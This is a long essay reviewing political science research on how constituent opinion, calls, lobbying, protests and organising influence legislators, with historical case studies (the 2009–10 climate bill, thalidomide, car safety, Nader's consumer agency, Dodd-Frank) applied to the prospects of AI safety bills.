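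Legislators' own ideology mattered much more than their constituents' opinions. When the two agreed, legislators voted with their district 93% of the time, but when they conflicted, only 28% of the time. Even in districts where more than 70% of voters were on one side, legislators with the opposite leaning voted with the district only 24% of the time. Legislators in competitive seats were no more likely to follow their district than those in safe seats, and those barred by term limits from running again behaved much like the rest.

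These results suggest that a poll showing 75% support is unlikely to persuade a hostile legislator by itself. They fit a theory in which voters choose representatives who broadly share their outlook, and those representatives then do what they think is right. Under this arrangement, voters are poorly represented on issues where they disagree with their usual party, as when a Republican district supports a higher minimum wage. A conservative district that wants AI regulated could be in the same position if its legislator sees the bill as more government interference.

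Constituents' opinion still had some effect. Matsusaka estimated that a legislator who was ideologically opposed to a law had a 20% chance of voting for it if 40% of the district supported it, and a 50% chance if 60% did. For a legislator with no leaning, the chance rose from 49% to 72% over the same range. Many legislators may have no leaning on AI safety, since neither party has a settled view of it. But the estimates are correlations, and they come only from final votes on bills that became law. They can't show whether public opinion would have persuaded a committee chair to schedule a bill that died without a vote.

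### Quiet politics

Most research on opinion and policy begins with issues that pollsters have asked about. The sociologist Paul Burstein instead sampled proposals before Congress at random, and found that polls on specific proposals were rare. Without such polls, nobody can say whether Congress followed the majority on most bills. If legislators pay more attention to the public on prominent issues, the usual studies overstate how responsive they are in general.

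Some evidence suggests that legislators follow majority opinion even when nobody organises it. Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion better on issues that got more attention, and that attention was one of the biggest influences on the match. In Matsusaka's data, legislators were 17 percentage points more likely to vote with their district on laws that had made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it hadn't covered. But when he compared votes by the same legislator, the gap shrank to about five points, which could easily be chance.

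A student thesis by Persano found that policy on several technical issues that get little public attention matched majority opinion better than policy on prominent moral issues such as abortion and gun control. But her examples include Medicaid expansion, a well-known issue that voters in several states have decided by ballot measure.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why low salience might help business in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. When voters aren't paying attention, a politician gains little from mastering a technical subject or opposing the firms it affects. Managers know the subject best, and officials and journalists rely on them to explain it, so managers usually get the rules they want. If the issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by overruling managers, whose expertise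 then gives them less influence. Gilens and Page note that E. E. Schattschneider had made a similar point decades earlier, arguing that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it.

AI safety bills fit this description well in some respects. Legislators have to decide how to define a frontier model, which incidents a developer must report and what an auditor should check, and many of the people who understand these questions work for the developers. AI now gets public attention, but the clauses of a bill still get very little. Someone very worried about AI may never learn that a legislature has removed the audit requirement from a bill and kept its title. Public attention might therefore help a bill pass without protecting what is in it, unless some organisation reads the amendments and tells people about them.

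Making AI safety more prominent also risks pushing the parties to take opposite sides on it. Legislators who are now undecided may then begin to vote by ideology, and Matsusaka's results suggest that constituents would have trouble changing those legislators' minds. Advocates who already have the votes they need may be better off with an insider strategy.

### When legislators misjudge their constituents

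Some legislators may vote against the majority because they don't know what it wants. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked thousands of state legislators and candidates to estimate how many of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans did so most. Broockman and Skovron suggested that this could be partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact politicians.

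These studies didn't cover AI, so they can't show whether legislators underestimate support for an AI safety bill. But legislators could easily misjudge public opinion on an issue that few constituents write to them about.

Legislators' ignorance of public opinion can't explain every unpopular vote. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing a form of aerial wolf hunting that voters had banned by initiative less than four years earlier. Every legislator could look up how their district had voted, yet the bill passed by 14 to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House. Voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 House districts. Matsusaka also reasoned that honest mistakes should occur mainly in closely divided districts, where the majority view is hard to identify, but found that votes against the majority were common even in lopsided ones.

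The best evidence that information can change votes is an experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) in New Mexico. They surveyed voters across the state about a proposed tax rebate, then sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the members of the state House before the vote. Members who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because the selection was random, differences in ideology or party are unlikely to explain the effect. The correlational studies cannot rule out these explanations as easily.

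The experiment covered one vote in one chamber, on a rebate that most people could understand at once. An AI safety bill is harder to describe, and the conflicting polls on SB 1047 give legislators reason to distrust new polls. A district poll would probably be most useful if it presented both sides' arguments fairly and its results went to members who had not yet taken a position. Polling wouldn't require a mass movement, but somebody would have to pay for enough interviews in each district to make the results believable.

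## Do letters, protests and members change how legislators vote?

Two field experiments found that calls and emails from constituents can change how state legislators vote, and one study found that the Tea Party rallies of 2009 changed votes in Congress. These studies concerned smoking, bullying and taxes, so how well they apply to an AI safety bill depends on how similar the politics are. Research on membership is mostly about how groups keep people active, and less about whether active members get laws passed.

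### Calls and emails from constituents

Legislators who get many letters in favour of a bill may vote for it more often only because people prefer writing to politicians who already agree with them. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, avoided this problem by working with campaigns that let him choose at random which legislators they would contact.

The first campaign was for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Its email software prompted supporters to write only to the legislators Bergan had selected, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023). Bergan estimates in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Each selected legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online post comparing Bergan's experiments. An effect from so few emails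 is less surprising given that a member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people. In a US House district, the same number of emails per resident would be about 760.

The second campaign supported a 2011 Michigan bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive calls from constituents or no calls. A consulting firm phoned people in the selected districts, read them a short case for the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. The target was 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks, depending on the group. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to vote for the bill on final passage.

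Michigan has 148 state legislators. If calls had the same effect on all of them, a campaign could gain about 18 votes by making 22 calls to each legislator, or some 3,300 calls in total. That would be enough to decide a close vote, though many votes aren't close.

Calls beyond the first 22 didn't seem to help. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that even a handful of calls stands out. But the experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the effects of 22 and 65 calls, or to show much about which legislators are easiest to persuade. Bergan and Cole tested ten characteristics, including party, ideology and how close the last election had been, and found no difference that remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

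The calls probably worked by giving legislators information about their districts. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, changed votes in New Mexico by sending legislators poll results, without any calls. The Michigan calls were much less representative of opinion than a poll, because the firm told people about a student who had died after an assault, gave no arguments against the bill, and connected only those who agreed to support it. A legislator who received 22 calls learned that at least 22 constituents would back the bill after hearing one side.

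Bergan expects calls to have less effect on issues that are more prominent or divide the parties. The bullying bill got little media coverage and there was little other campaigning, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. AI safety bills are similar in that neither party has a settled position on them. But unlike the bullying bill, they have opponents who can pay for their own lobbyists and advertisements. The Michigan experiment can't show how much calls achieve when the other side is calling too.

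Both experiments also measured recorded votes, but many AI safety bills fail at other stages. Calls might also influence a committee chair or a governor, but a campaign would then need to persuade one particular person, and it may have few supporters among that person's constituents. An average gain of 12 points across a chamber helps little if that person is among the majority whom calls don't sway.

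### Why lobbyists' briefings made no difference

Lobbyists who gave legislators expert information had no detectable effect in the four experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). In the first, a disabled veteran well known in a southern state legislature briefed randomly chosen members, in person, on bills to help veterans. Members he was assigned to brief cosponsored 13.5% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. An increase as large as the one in Michigan would be very hard to reconcile with that result.

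The other three experiments are weaker evidence because few or no legislators did what they were asked. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators in a northern state to tweet their support for education funding, and also sent a random selection a one-page research summary. Everyone got the request, so the experiments tested only whether the summary helped. Between 1% and 4% tweeted, whether or not they received the summary. In the last experiment, a trade association emailed half the legislators, and nobody in either half tweeted.

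In the veterans experiment, a legislative staffer also gave some members the same information. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. Members briefed by the staffer cosponsored 26.7% of the bills, partly because he happened to be assigned more of the popular ones. The adjusted effect was 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points, so the conclusion may still be right.

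The most likely reason these results differ from Bergan's is that the messengers were different. Legislators learn what somebody in the district wants from a constituent's call, whereas they learn what a bill would do from a lobbyist's briefing. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan that tested both kinds of messenger. A call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents increased support.

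What the campaigns asked for may matter too. At final passage, a legislator has to vote or visibly avoid voting, whereas nobody notices if she doesn't tweet. Most of the lobbyists' contacts were also brief. In another experiment that Camp and colleagues discuss, lobbying a legislator's staff worked when the lobbyist took them to dinner but not when the meeting was in the capitol.

These results count against having experts brief as many legislators as possible shortly before a vote, which is one version of the insider strategy. They count much less against having experts help a sponsor draft a bill, because Camp and colleagues worked with bills whose content was largely settled. The researchers point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are setting the agenda or writing amendments.

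Both expert information and stories can get legislators to look at material on AI policy. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI. Some emails contained expert information and others told a story. Although AI is a technical subject, the stories were about as effective as the expert information at getting legislators to engage with the think tank's material. This is encouraging for citizens who want to write about AI but are not experts. However, the experiment measured engagement, such as following a link, and a legislator who reads about AI may still vote against regulating it.

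### How far this applies to Congress

A member of Congress hears from far more people than a state legislator does. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 22 calls would have been about 2% of one week's total. The post estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take around 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress.

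The Michigan figure comes from multiplying the effect of each message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a small shift in votes would change the outcome. That chance is low because most votes aren't close, so the estimate is much higher than the 3,300 calls needed to reach every legislator. The federal figure scales the Michigan figure up by population, then doubles it because Congress is more prominent. It isn't based on any experiment in Congress, and the post gives a range of 810,000 to 17 million.

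The estimate also assumes that every message has the same effect. If the first few calls have most of the effect, as the Michigan results weakly suggest, a campaign should spread its calls across many offices instead of sending thousands to one. But a few calls may not stand out in a congressional office.

How people contact legislators probably matters as well. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, senior congressional staff gave the most weight to in-person visits and the least to form letters, though most said form letters had some influence. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to constituents, so their ranking of these methods is more believable than their claims about how much influence each one has. Identical emails take almost no effort to send, so even a thousand of them are weak evidence of how strongly the senders feel.

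When the post appeared, ControlAI and PauseAI, two groups that campaign on AI risk, had online letter tools that made it easy to send a message of general concern. Bergan's campaigns instead asked legislators to support a particular bill. A legislator who agrees that AI is dangerous could reply sympathetically to a general letter without committing to anything.

### Persuading people without getting them to act

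A campaign also has to persuade people to make the calls, and messages that change opinions can discourage action. In experiments summarised by 50CAN, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about the threat to the reader's health or food supply made people more supportive of environmental action, but it reduced the number who signed a petition, by 13% for the health message and 15% for the food message. Levine and Kline think reminding people of what they stand to lose makes them less generous with their time and money.

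In a later experiment, a message about how current energy use harms public health again reduced signatures, while one about the health benefits of clean energy increased them. AI safety groups have a similar choice between describing a catastrophe and describing what a law would achieve. The climate results suggest testing both kinds of message by measuring what people do, since a poll might favour the less effective one. They don't show that frightening messages always discourage action, since a new threat could affect people differently from one they have heard about for decades.

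The messenger can also put people off. Arceneaux and Kolodny (2006) found that a liberal group's door-to-door canvassing hurt its cause among Republicans who shared its core position. The study looked at voters, not legislators, but an AI group that wants Republican voters' support has reason to care who canvasses them. The effect could be even stronger if the group had endorsed Democrats on other issues.

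### What rain revealed about the Tea Party rallies

Large protests tend to happen where many people already support the cause, so comparing places with large and small protests exaggerates what protesting achieves. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from that of existing support. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part in rallies across the United States held by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The date was the deadline for filing taxes, so organisers couldn't move the rallies to avoid rain.

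The method has four steps:

1. Classify each county as rainy or dry on the day, with a tenth of an inch of rain as the threshold. Of 2,758 counties, 588 were rainy.
2. Compare attendance in rainy and dry counties that had a similar chance of rain in April, similar populations and similar past election results. Fewer people protested where it rained.
3. Compare what happened later in the same counties, such as how people voted in the 2010 midterm elections. Since rain fell more or less at random, any difference should be due to its effect on the rallies.
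4. Divide the second difference by the first to get the effect of each protester:

*effect per protester* = *change in later votes due to rain* / *change in attendance due to rain*.

Rain reduced the Republican vote by about 1% of a county's population, and each protester added an estimated 12.6 Republican votes. These figures imply that rain kept only about eight in every 10,000 people at home. It is unlikely that each of them would have persuaded a dozen voters in person. More plausibly, a well-attended rally started a local group that recruited, raised money and campaigned for another 18 months.

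The calculation in step 4 assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance, which Madestam and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Rain could also have made a rally less enjoyable for those who came, or less attractive to journalists. In that case the figure per protester would be wrong, but the comparison in step 3 would still show that a successful rally mattered.

Rain on 15 April 2009 didn't predict how counties had voted in 2008, as it would have if rainy counties were simply more Democratic. Madestam and colleagues also repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, when there were no rallies, and none produced a combined effect as large.

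The rallies affected Congress in two ways. More Democratic members retired where the weather had been dry, and members who stayed voted more conservatively. The shift in voting was about 1.9 points on a conservative group's 100-point voting score, with a standard error of 0.9. That shift is small and only just distinguishable from chance. It is an average over many votes, so it can't show whether the rallies changed the outcome of any particular bill.

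Madestam and colleagues think the Tea Party rallies mattered mainly because people met there and stayed involved. They found no sign that the effect faded as legislators got better information from polls and elections. It should have faded if the rallies had mattered only as evidence of what constituents wanted, which is how legislators seem to have treated phone calls. Interviews by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson also support this explanation, since many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who first met at a rally.

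### When protests help and when they backfire

Dickens's *Do protests work?* reviewed five natural experiments on American protests, including the Tea Party study, and estimated a 90% chance that protests work in some contexts. Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

Some of the evidence Dickens reviewed is good. Rain in a county on the first Earth Day in 1970 predicted more birth defects there a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker support for controlling pollution. Rain on other days did not predict more birth defects. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar test, because rain in periods before the protests also seemed to predict the election result. He left that study out of his combined estimates.

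His main estimate, of about 12 points of vote share for each percentage point of the population protesting, combines only the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March. When he added two imaginary studies that found no effect, to allow for researchers not publishing such results, the estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. All five studies were about large national movements, so they can't show what a few dozen people achieve outside an AI company's office.

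Most of these studies measured elections or public opinion. Dickens writes that none of them tested whether protests influence policy, although his table includes the Tea Party's effect on votes in Congress. The Tea Party result is the review's most direct evidence on how legislators behave, and it comes from a movement that could threaten them with defeat in a primary.

Politicians seem to notice who is protesting. In a 2017 study, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, and varied how many people took part, whether they agreed, how committed they were and how respectable they seemed. The number of protesters and their agreement had the most effect on the politicians' views and what they said they would do. Some AI campaigners want safety standards and others want a halt to development, so a joint march would need a demand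 that both groups could support.

Protest may also increase the influence of existing public support on legislation. In a 2007 study, Jon Agnone compared federal environmental laws passed each year from 1960 to 1998 with protests and opinion polls. Public opinion had more influence on legislation when protests had drawn attention to the issue. If the same holds for AI safety, protest could help, because the issue has high public support but low salience. But Agnone's findings are correlations, and something else, such as an oil spill, could have caused both the protests and the laws.

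Violence is much more likely to backfire. Omar Wasow used rainfall to study the violent protests of the 1960s, and his results imply that the protests reduced the Democratic vote among white Americans by about 5.6 points. Laboratory studies have found that extreme but less violent tactics, such as blocking traffic, reduce support for the movement that uses them.

Radical tactics may still help other groups in the same movement. In online experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people who read about a group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause, because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. But the participants read about clearly separate groups, and a legislator who can't tell AI safety groups apart might hold the radicals' behaviour against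 all of them.

### Keeping members active

The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes between mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to take an action, and organising, which means training people to take responsibility and recruit others. A group that only mobilises can get thousands of people to send one email and have nobody to call on when a committee amends the bill a month later. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared local chapters of two national associations that had similar communities but very different levels of activity. The most active chapters did both, offering quick actions to many people and then asking some of them to run things.

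Those comparisons can't rule out that some chapters had keener members to begin with. Han's later field experiments are stronger evidence on that point. More people signed petitions, recruited others and came to meetings when an organisation's messages tried to build a relationship with them. None of these studies measured how legislators voted, so the case for organising depends on separate evidence that calls and visits from constituents influence legislators.

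The clearest evidence that organising can change policy comes from local campaigns against underage drinking. 50CAN describes a randomised trial that Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues ran in 15 communities in rural Minnesota and Wisconsin. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, including 141 who met monthly to lead the work. Police, alcohol sellers and event organisers changed their practices, and sellers became less likely to serve young people. In a second trial, in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, alcohol purchases by buyers who looked young fell by 18 percentage points.

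Only about 6% of the recruits became leaders, and there were nearly 11 one-to-one meetings for each leader. An AI group that wanted a similar core in every competitive legislative district would need many paid organisers, or volunteers who could do the same job. The people it was trying to influence would also be further away. Residents could speak to a local shopkeeper in person and see whether he had stopped selling to teenagers, but they can't easily see whether a developer is following its safety plan.

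Members also need some sign that their work is having an effect. Mark Buntaine and colleagues studied 1,905 people who had volunteered to report on local conditions to their government. The volunteers didn't report more often when local leaders praised them or when a neighbour nominated them for the role, but they kept reporting when they saw evidence that officials were responding. A group campaigning for a bill that may take several years could show members smaller results along the way, such as a legislator agreeing to a meeting or becoming a cosponsor.

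## Have other laws with diffuse benefits passed without a mass movement?

Congress has passed several strong laws with diffuse benefits and no mass movement behind them, usually after a scandal or a disaster. It has also rejected proposals that polled well and had the support of a president and many organisations. Much of the argument over whether such laws need an organised base concerns the climate bill of 2009 and 2010.

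### Why the climate bill failed

The bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Everyone would have gained a little from a more stable climate, while coal and oil producers, and the states that depend on them, would have borne much of the cost. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never held a final vote, and in July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on finding the 60 votes he needed.

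In *Naming the Problem*, Theda Skocpol (2013) argued that the bill's supporters had relied too heavily on an insider strategy. They worked mainly through the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), in which more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several large environmental groups negotiated a detailed plan for Congress. The environmentalists assumed that corporate backing would bring Republican votes, but no Republican senator supported the bill. Skocpol thought this was because right-wing activists and donors by then had more influence over Republicans than chief executives did.

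Skocpol also thought the bargain favoured the companies. A company could help write the plan to get the best possible terms, and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups couldn't hedge in this way, and leaving would have ended the deal, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters. AI safety groups that negotiate a bill with developers would face the same problem if the developers' trade associations kept opposing it.

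The climate campaign was well funded. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Clean Energy Works reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising and sent some 200 organisers into 28 states after the House vote. But campaigners used their advertisements to urge people to care about climate change and told them little about the bill. In May 2009, only 24% of respondents in a Rasmussen poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents had a simpler message, that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

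Skocpol compared this with the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, raised $47 million over two years and had partners in dozens of states before President Obama took office. In January 2010, Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which took away the Democrats' 60th vote and nearly defeated the health bill. HCAN then dropped its demand for a government-run insurance plan, and its local affiliates pressed House Democrats to pass what was left. No comparable network was pressing for the climate bill.

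### The critics, and what two cases can show

Eric Pooley disagreed with Skocpol in Grist, an environmental news site. He had written a book about the climate campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, so he was defending his own employer. He said USCAP was the biggest reason the House passed the bill, and was one part of a plan that also included outside pressure. He argued that the opportunity created by the 2008 election was too brief to build a movement. He blamed the bill's defeat on the recession, the oil industry's money and Obama's decision to push health care instead.

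Pooley conceded that many environmental groups with strong local networks had stayed out because the bill's content didn't excite them. This supports Skocpol's case. If concessions to business made the bill unattractive to the people most likely to campaign for it, the insider bargain reduced the public pressure the bill needed.

David Roberts, also writing in Grist, thought luck had played a large part. He believed the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at a different time, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy. He considered the Republican Party's move to the right the main cause of the failure, but he agreed that campaigners had mistaken favourable polls for organised supporters. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, insisted that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama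 could have passed it by reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster.

Skocpol answered her critics in Grist two months after her report came out, and denied that the climate bill had been a near miss. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democratic senators had joined Republicans in voting to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. In her report, she had already argued against blaming the recession, since the health bill passed during the same slump. She had also found that the White House treated the two bills in much the same way, and that Obama rounded up House votes for the climate bill months before he did for health care.

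Skocpol's comparison makes it hard to blame the climate bill's failure on the recession or the president alone. It is much weaker evidence that a network like HCAN would have saved the bill, because the climate and health bills differed in other important ways. All 60 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus had voted for the health bill in December 2009, before Brown's victory. The House could therefore pass the Senate's text, and the remaining changes needed only a simple majority. But 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill, and it passed the House only because eight Republicans voted for it.

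The health law also promised insurance to more than 30 million people, each of whom stood to gain far more than anyone would from slightly less warming. Either difference could explain the two outcomes even if HCAN had no effect. People who had worked on the health bill in Washington dismissed HCAN's contribution when Skocpol and the political scientist Lawrence Jacobs interviewed them. Skocpol thinks they were wrong, and insiders have a reason to keep the credit for themselves. But her evidence is when and where HCAN was active, not a count of the votes it changed.

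Organisation may have mattered most among the climate bill's opponents. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* describes a 2013 symposium at which Skocpol argued that more than 950 local Tea Party groups, together with wealthy conservative groups, kept Republican legislators from compromising. Mike Tidwell, who ran a regional climate group, told the same audience that people usually act to block something they dislike and rarely to promote something they support. AI safety bills have mostly faced firms, investors and trade associations, which have money but not hundreds of local groups that could unseat a legislator in a primary. These bills may therefore need less organised support than the climate bill did.

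### Two laws that followed a scandal

In 1962, Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that a medicine works before they sell it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for tighter drug rules for more than two years, but few of his colleagues had listened. By July 1962 his bill was losing momentum, so he alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused thousands of European babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs.

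Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States, but the American distributor had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and doctors later linked the drug to deformities in 17 babies in the United States. Less than three months after Kefauver went to the press, both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

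Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the existing law, which already required proof of safety. The FDA wrote some new provisions to prevent a similar disaster, but the requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a different problem. Kefauver got that requirement passed because he had a bill ready when the public became alarmed. An AI disaster might similarly help pass whichever bill was ready, even if that bill would not have prevented the disaster.

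The 1966 car safety law also owed a lot to a scandal. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, an official history, notes that Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Ralph Nader both published articles in April 1959 arguing that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars and didn't. The articles had little effect for six years. Then Senator Abraham Ribicoff began an investigation, with Nader as an unpaid consultant. His subcommittee held 11 hearings between March 1965 and March 1966 and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022).

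Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out in November 1965 and at first sold steadily but not spectacularly. General Motors had hired private detectives to look for ways to discredit him. The day after Nader testified in February 1966, two of them followed him into a Senate office building. When the subcommittee's chief counsel found out, he told Senator Ribicoff he thought this meant a strong auto safety bill would pass.

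In March the president of General Motors apologised to Nader at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller. Congress strengthened President Johnson's proposal. The Senate first passed the car standards 76 to 0, and the House approved the final version 365 to 0. Neither Nader nor Ribicoff had a membership organisation that could have produced such margins. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* (2021) cites the historian Lizabeth Cohen, who traced the consumer activism of the following years to Nader's fight with General Motors. If she is right, much of the consumer movement came after the law.

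In both cases a legislator was already working on the problem, experts had given him a remedy, and reporters had a company to investigate. Advocates can arrange the first two, but they can't count on a company doing something as newsworthy as hiring detectives. The harm was also already visible. Road accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965, according to the Levin Center, so supporters of car safety didn't have to persuade people that the danger was real. Supporters of an AI safety bill are trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

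### The consumer agency that Congress rejected

Twelve years later, Nader had far more organisation behind him but lost. He wanted Congress to create a small federal office to represent consumers before other agencies and in court. It would have cost about $15 million a year at first and had no regulatory power. A Harris survey found 55% in favour and 28% against. President Carter supported the bill, and in *Consumer Agency Legislation* he listed more than 100 businesses that also supported it, including Mobil and Montgomery Ward. The House defeated it by 227 votes to 189 on 8 February 1978 (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*).

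The Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Protection Act H.R. 6805* (1977) describes how earlier versions of the bill won majorities but still failed. The Senate passed one by 74 to 4, and it died in the House Rules Committee. In the next Congress the House passed one by 344 to 44, and a Senate filibuster stopped it. By the 1975–76 Congress the House majority had shrunk to 208 to 199, and President Ford had promised a veto. When there was finally a president who wanted to sign the bill, the House no longer had a majority for it. Because the bill could be blocked at several stages, its opponents had had eight years to change legislators' minds.

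Nader's allies tried to mobilise the public, but they started late. In *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*, Calabrese called the campaign an entirely new kind of lobbying for Nader, who had relied on the national media and seen little need to press members in their districts. In the summer of 1977, on a budget of $15,000 to $20,000, volunteers in 83 districts persuaded nearly 43,000 voters to send their representative a letter and a nickel, the office's annual cost to each American. The organisers said six of the targeted members had since announced their support and at least six more had agreed privately.

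Twelve members out of 83 is about 14%, close to the effect of constituents' calls in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment. But the organisers did the counting themselves and had no control group, and some members might have declared support anyway. The letters also irritated some people. Representative Samuel Stratton of New York said that if the campaign affected him at all, it made him more inclined to vote no.

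The opponents had more money and their own local allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups organised letters and visits from employers in members' districts, and one group paid a service to supply newspapers with ready-made editorials. The Chamber also publicised a poll that asked about adding the agency on top of all the existing ones, which 81% opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 used a similar approach 49 years later.

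House leaders planned a vote for November 1977 but postponed it because they doubted they could win. Supporters counted ten members who had been ready to vote yes in November but did not in February.

In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader blamed business donations, writing that members and staff had repeatedly told him they had no objection to the bill but couldn't afford to lose business donors. Other members gave different reasons. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, objected to the cost and to "another bureaucracy" (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978). Some moderates also feared challengers from the right. Members have reason to hide donors' influence and Nader had reason to emphasise it, so it's hard to say how much money mattered.

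This defeat is better evidence that organising matters than the climate bill is. The proposed agency had a popular cause, a famous advocate and a sympathetic president, but no scandal, and its opponents were organised in members' districts. Its benefits were also hard to picture, since people could imagine a collapsing steering column more easily than a consumer lawyer at a hearing on air fares. The benefits of an office that reads AI safety reports may also be hard to picture, as the polling on SB 1047's new state division suggested.

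### What a financial crisis made possible

In July 2010, the month Reid gave up on the climate bill, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act tightened oversight of large banks and created a much more powerful consumer agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can write rules for lenders and punish those who break them. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007.

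Before Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, more than 200 unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations had formed a coalition called Americans for Financial Reform. They were mostly existing groups with lobbyists, not a mass movement. The Occupy Wall Street protests began more than a year after the signing.

Dodd-Frank passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour, so the filibuster and the recession did not stop every major regulation in that Congress. But because the recession began with bank failures, it made banks easier to regulate, while it made people more worried about the cost of limiting emissions. The case supports the idea that public anger can replace organised membership, at least for long enough to pass a law.

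The law's opponents still won concessions. Car dealers, who have businesses in almost every congressional district, got an exemption from the new bureau. Banks had automatically faced the strictest oversight once they held $50 billion in assets, but in 2018, when the crisis was no longer in the news, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. A disaster can help pass a law, but the law's supporters will probably need a lasting organisation to defend it.

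### Allies instead of members

In *Strength in Numbers*, Gunnar Trumbull (2012) rejects the usual reading of Olson, that diffuse interests are too hard to organise to influence policy. He argues that the main difficulty is legitimation, meaning persuading legislators that the public's aims deserve more weight than industry's. Activists do this by joining with regulators and some firms in what he calls legitimacy coalitions. They need a story that links the coalition's demands to a wider public interest, such as protection from harm or access to goods. His examples of industry losing to such coalitions include farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

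Pepper Culpepper, who wrote *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, called this a "bold and startling claim" in an endorsement quoted in P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day*. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the managers Culpepper describes do best when nobody outside the industry understands the issue, and the activists Trumbull describes recruit officials and rival firms who understand it. According to the Cato Institute review of Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study, interests rarely lobby alone, and businesses and citizens' groups are often on the same side.

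The car safety law fits Trumbull's argument well. Moynihan was an assistant secretary of labor when he hired Nader as a consultant in 1964, and Ribicoff was a former health secretary. Supporters could also present the bill simply as protection from harm.

The consumer agency is harder for Trumbull to explain, since the president and more than 100 businesses supported it. He could reply that the story failed because opponents had persuaded legislators that the issue was big government. That may be true, but if the only sign that a coalition has legitimacy is that it wins, legitimacy can't explain why it won. A fair test would have to measure how legislators regard each side before the vote.

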